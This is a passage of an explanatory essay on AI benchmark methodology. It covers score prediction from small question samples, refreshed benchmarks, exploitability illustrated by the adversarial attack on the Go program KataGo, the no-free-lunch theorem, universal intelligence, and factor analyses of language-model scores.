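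Other methods choose one small set of questions in advance and use it to predict each model's score on the full benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 selected questions are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000. The predictions rely on patterns in earlier models' results, and these may not hold for a much better model.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of predicting benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks, using 50 questions for each new model. In one test, they split the models at random into earlier and new ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table shows the average error for some of the methods, in percentage points.

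| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| P-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| GP-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

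The regressions were the most accurate for models similar to those they were fitted on, but their errors for stronger models were almost three times those of a plain average. They pull predictions towards the scores they were fitted on, so they tend to fail for models outside that range. The two methods based on item response theory were much more accurate than the regressions for stronger models, but slightly less accurate than the plain average.

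AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models, which it did on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses the earlier models' results to predict the new model's chance of success on every question, then adjusts the sample's score:

estimate = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested questions − average prediction on tested questions),

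where n is the number of questions tested and N is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 60% on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the predictions average 62% on those 50 and 70% on the rest. The sample was probably harder than the benchmark as a whole, so the estimate rises to 60 + 0.95 × 8 = 67.6%. If the predictions are useless, the two averages will be about equal and the estimate will stay close to the sample score.

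Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random sample twice as large beats every method, even for similar models, but their average results support this only for stronger models. For similar models, the regressions did better with 50 questions than a plain average did with 100.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar test on the top 30% of models, in which random sampling again beat every method except AIPW. These studies tested fixed sets of questions. In the closest test of an adaptive method, ATLAS was calibrated on models released before May 2024, and the error in its ability estimates rose from 0.084 to 0.126 for later models. This is a milder test because the later models were not necessarily stronger.

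Adaptive tests have a further problem with models stronger than the calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that all questions no calibration model solved get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model quickly reaches these questions, and their difficulty ratings don't show which are harder. Some may also have wrong answer keys, like many of the questions that survive a panel filter. Fluid Benchmarking had success in avoiding mislabelled questions, but Hofmann and colleagues measured this on models still in training, so it may not hold for much stronger models.

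### Refreshed benchmarks

Benchmark builders can also replace or remove questions as the whole field improves. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, had people write questions that a current model got wrong, then repeated the process with stronger models. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but scores from different rounds are not comparable. A model that scores 50% on the second round may be much better than one that scores 60% on the first.

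Removing questions has a similar effect. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a method that removes most of the questions that seven leading open models all answer correctly and confidently. It also removes near-duplicates and questions that the models can answer from the options alone. The method reduced ARC from 3,530 questions to 1,097. The score of the best model, Qwen2-72B, fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, but the ranking of the 11 models barely changed.

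Comparing scores on the original ARC with scores on the reduced version would be misleading. Llama 3 8B scored 88.3% on the original and 72.1% on the reduced version. Its score on the original is higher than the score of the much larger Qwen2-72B on the reduced version. Builders who only remove questions can correct old scores from stored answers, but if they add questions, they have to run the old models again, which may no longer be possible.

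Item response theory can put old and new questions on a common scale if some models have answered both. Suppose the same ten models have an average ability of 0.4 on the old questions' scale and −0.6 on the new one, with the same spread. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale aligns it with the old one. ATLAS uses this technique to combine groups of questions that Li and colleagues calibrated separately. The link again assumes that both sets measure the same ability. If the old questions test arithmetic and the new ones test law, the calculation still produces a common scale, but a higher value on it may only mean that a model is better at law.

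## Win rate, average score and general ability

People often take a high score as a sign that a system is capable in general. The reasoning has several steps:

1. The system wins most of its games, or has a high average score, on some suite of opponents or tasks.
2. The suite is a fair sample of what general ability covers.
3. One common ability explains the results across these tasks, so it should carry over to other tasks.
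4. The system is therefore generally able.

Most of the selection effects covered so far make the score misleading. But even a correct score supports a conclusion about general ability only if the sample of opponents and tasks is fair and a common ability exists.

### Exploitability

A high average win rate can hide a disastrous result against one opponent. A program that wins 99% of its games against each of 999 opponents and 3% against one more still averages 98.9%.

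Exploitability measures the worst case instead. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

exploitability = the best possible opponent's expected score − that opponent's expected score if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play gives each side an expected score of 50%. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper, so its exploitability is 50 points, the maximum. A player who picks at random has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can expect more than 50% against it.

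Suppose both players enter a tournament in which 90% of the opponents always choose scissors and 10% always choose paper. If a draw counts as half a win, the rock player's win rate is 90% and the random player's is 50%. The rock player has the higher win rate even though it is more exploitable.

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best opponent for a Go program. Any opponent researchers find gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If they find none that exploits it, the program may be hard to exploit, or they may not have searched well enough.

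### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such an opponent for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations it examines.

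The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could check which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

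Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If perfect play gives each side a 50% win rate, averaged over both colours, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

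To win, the adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary plays poorly against people. A Go novice on the team beat it in both published games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it on a Go server for a month. It ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level, over more than 2,300 games. The adversary chose its moves as if its opponents were KataGo, so these results may slightly understate its ability.

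An Elo rating fit only to the 1,000 games between the adversary and KataGo would place the adversary about 620 points higher. The adversary's win rate against KataGo is real, but it is not evidence of skill at Go, because the results are intransitive. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat the adversary.

The weakness is also broader than one sequence of moves. An expert on the team learned the trap from the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

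### Defences and the state of play

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence alternated nine times between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small areas of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program.

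| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Visits by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 82% | 1,000,000 |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

Both kinds of retraining helped, since the undefended program lost more often even with 15 times as much search. They worked best against attacks that already existed. After nine rounds, the final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained separately using less than 5% of the computation that went into the program, won 81% of its games at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. A win rate against known attacks is therefore another average over a selected list of opponents, and it can be high even when exploitability is also high.

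More search has a similar effect. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project, reports that KataGo's December 2023 network lost 65% of its games to one new adversary at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The researchers also found a different weakness in this network, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

KataGo has since adopted its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but this is evidence about ordinary positions. Stronger play alone does not show that the weakness has gone, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also played at a top human level with enough search and was still vulnerable to the ring trap.

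KataGo's latest well-known defeat does not show that it is still vulnerable to the ring trap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The deciding game was a contest over territory without fierce fighting in the middle, which does not resemble the ring trap. The match is evidence of how far KataGo leads the best human under those conditions, but only new attacks on the current networks could show how exploitable they are.

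### When the worst case matters

The choice between average and worst-case results depends on who selects the opponents. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games mainly needs good average play. Players had used the program that way since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their study.

When an organiser offers a prize to anyone who beats KataGo, the entrants choose their own strategy and can study published games. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of games against ordinary entrants and 3% against those who know the trap. If a share q of the entrants know it, KataGo's win rate is 99 − 96q percent, which is 98% if one entrant in a hundred knows the trap and 51% if half do. A win rate from before the trap became public would not predict either figure reliably. The same applies to a fraud detector or a spam filter, whose opponents change their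 behaviour once they find something that works.

Exploitability has drawbacks as a general standard too. A weakness that anyone can find in a day counts the same as one that would take centuries of computation to find. Perfect play is infeasible in Go, so every practical player has some weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask three narrower questions: whether an opponent can make the program commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more. Researchers can measure all three, at least roughly, without knowing the best possible opponent.

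### No free lunch

Similarly, an average over tasks requires a fair sample of "all tasks", which is hard to find. If every conceivable task is given equal weight, every system gets the same average score. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, for learning methods in 1996.

Suppose a system has to label ten pictures "yes" or "no" and has already seen the correct labels of eight. The other two labels could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the system answers, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two and none right in the last, so its average across the four cases is 50%, the same as flipping a coin. This is true for any number of pictures and however the system learned from the labels it saw.

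The usual reply is that real tasks share structure. Most tasks in Wolpert's average have no pattern. Of all the ways to label 1,000 pictures "yes" or "no", fewer than one in 10^30 has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. Most tasks people care about are in that minority. Photographs of cats resemble one another, and sentences follow a grammar, so a system that finds such patterns can do well on many tasks.

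This reply is correct, so the theorem does not rule out general ability. But the reply requires some tasks to count more than others, and someone has to decide how much more.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They consider every environment that a computer could simulate, where an environment is anything that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a maze or a board game. An agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over all of them:

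intelligence of agent π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V is the agent's expected total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Simpler environments count more, but every environment has some weight. No method can compute K for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a practical test of it.

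The length of a program also depends on the reference machine that runs it. A translator program can convert one machine's programs for another, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. But a 30-bit translator still allows weights to differ by a factor of a billion.

Even a small difference can change a ranking. Model A from the first section scores 90% on coding and 50% on law, while model B scores 70% on both. If one reference machine needs 10 bits for the coding environment and 13 for the legal one, coding counts eight times as much as law, and A leads 86% to 70%. If another machine needs 13 bits for coding and 10 for law, A's score falls to 54% and B leads.

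Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. Their construction assigns the shortest programs to environments that work normally while the agent sticks to that behaviour, but give no further reward once it does anything else. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

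Allowing only ordinary programming languages would not settle the weights, because there is no accepted criterion for an ordinary machine and the example with A and B works without a contrived one. Many comparisons between very strong and very weak agents might still come out the same in every ordinary language. Benchmark builders make the equivalent choice more directly when they pick the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

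Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a related objection to real benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They compare this museum to ImageNet and to GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, which researchers had treated as measures of general progress in vision and language. They argue that a benchmark is always a limited collection from a particular context, so it cannot represent general ability, and that developers should test systems for specific, stated purposes.

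This is a convincing objection to the idea that a benchmark can contain everything. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a limited set of tasks can predict results on the rest, because such prediction depends on how strongly results on different tasks correlate.

### Correlated scores and a common ability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this by a general factor, an ability that all the tests draw on. Language models show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 591 models in which scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73.

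Factor analysis looks for such shared abilities in a table of scores. With a single factor, it describes each score, after rescaling, as

score = loading × factor + a part specific to that benchmark.

A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. If one factor explains everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

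The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many unrelated skills can also produce high correlations between tests if each test uses a lot of them. Suppose there are ten equally important skills and every test uses eight. Any two tests then share at least six, so their correlation is at least 0.75, even though there is no general ability.

AI models' scores on different subjects can also correlate because their training data has changed in similar ways over time. If developers add more mathematics and more legal text every year, scores on both subjects rise together, even if training on one doesn't improve the other. The correlation would then predict little about a new model trained on extra mathematics but no extra law.

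### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a single ability explains a model's scores on many benchmarks, and it treats each benchmark like one question in item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original fit, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit excluded models with results on three or fewer, because they do little to connect the benchmarks to one another.

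In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. The record is 24 points above GPT-5's score, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The meaning of those 24 points depends on the benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that its collection is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work. The method also uses one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence, as it would in a plain average.

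The single number fits the data fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. In a separate analysis of almost the same data, Greg Burnham found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness". Models high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

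### One factor or three?

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of practical work measure something that a general index misses. The data came from a public leaderboard whose operator, Artificial Analysis, runs every test itself. They covered 12 benchmarks, and Zhu classed four of them, including GDPval, as economic. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. A configuration is one model at one setting, so the same model can appear several times.

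Zhu chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, a rule fixed in advance. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes 1 unit of variation, and the method measures how many units lie along each dimension. It keeps a dimension only if its value is higher than in 95% of random datasets of the same size. The first dimension had a value of 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79. The second had a value of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there is only one factor, so the economic benchmarks do not form a separate one.

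Zhu also explored a three-factor solution, although no criterion in the study selected that number of factors. The table shows the loadings after correction for the models' release dates.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (economic) | Tasks on a command line | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval (economic) | Professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
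| Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult command-line coding | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge, with a penalty for invented answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| τ³-Banking (economic) | Banking procedures | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench (economic) | Using software tools | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
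| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

All four economic benchmarks have their highest loading on the first factor, which Zhu describes as agentic, meaning work in several steps with tools. The label fits imperfectly, because AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, has a higher loading on this factor than two of the economic benchmarks. The third factor is almost the same as CritPt. The factors also overlap heavily, and two of the three pairs have correlations of 0.67 and 0.72. The loadings are uncertain, with an interval for τ²-Bench that runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The three-factor solution is a hypothesis that still has to be tested on another dataset.

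Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the models' scores on the dominant factor. The first of the three factors accounted for 74.5% of what the benchmarks share before the correction for release date and 59.6% after it, but with only 96 configurations, the interval for this drop includes zero. The correction also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly for reasons unrelated to the particular tests.

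### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the factors

A factor can appear only if several benchmarks share it. Suppose that any two coding tests correlate at 0.8, as do any two law tests, but a coding test and a law test correlate at only 0.3. Two researchers study the same 96 models, each using 12 tests and Zhu's thresholds.

| Tests | First dimension | Second dimension | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
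| 6 coding, 6 law | 6.8 (57%) | 3.2 (27%) | 2 |
| 11 coding, 1 law | 9.1 (76%) | 0.9 (7%) | 1 |

The first researcher concludes there are two abilities and the second concludes there is one, although both studied the same models with the same skills. An analysis with only one law test cannot separate legal skill from the quirks of that test.

Zhu's main analysis included no image benchmarks, so it could not have found a vision factor. It left out MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark with images, because too few scores were available, and including it would have reduced the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. In Burnham's analysis, which included image benchmarks, weak vision was part of the second dimension.

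The results also depend on the models sampled and the rule for keeping factors. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Among the earlier studies that Zhu reviews, one found a single dominant factor, another found three in 29 models on 27 tasks, and a third, which used a more permissive rule, found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The number of factors therefore depends on the benchmarks, models and rule used, and none of these studies settles how many abilities language models have.

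Factor analysis ignores how high the scores are, so even a perfect general factor would not be enough to show general ability. Zhu, as is usual, first rescaled every benchmark to an average of zero, so the factors would be the same if every model had scored 30 points lower on GDPval. A common factor can show that models that are better at one task tend to be better at another, even if all of them are bad at the second.

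### The reply from predictive success

Defenders of general scores can point out that the scores make good predictions, without settling how many abilities there are. If a small set of benchmarks predicts results on tasks outside it, the set doesn't have to contain everything, and Raji and colleagues' objection is much weaker.

There is good evidence that a model's average score predicts its score on a benchmark left out of the average. Zhu predicted scores on each of twelve economic benchmarks from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. Three factors had a similar advantage on the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic tasks. The advantage was clear for linear methods, which predicted best, but it reversed for methods based on decision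 trees. A single number therefore captured most of the information that the other benchmarks gave about the missing one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median explained 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models.

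These results justify using a general index to predict scores on similar tests, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Zhu could draw on three economic benchmarks when predicting scores on the fourth, and METR's tasks are mainly software problems that a program can grade, much like many of the benchmarks in the index. Models did much worse on METR's later tests of judgement, which suggests that success may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of task.

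The index also explains more of the variation in results when the models compared differ widely in ability. Suppose the index measures ability exactly, and results on a new task equal ability plus a task-specific part with a standard deviation of 4 points. Among models from several years, whose abilities have a standard deviation of 10, the index explains 100/116, or 86%, of the variation. Among current leading models, whose abilities have a standard deviation of 3, it explains 9/25, or 36%. An index can therefore track progress over the years very well but still be poor at predicting which of two current models will do better on a particular job.
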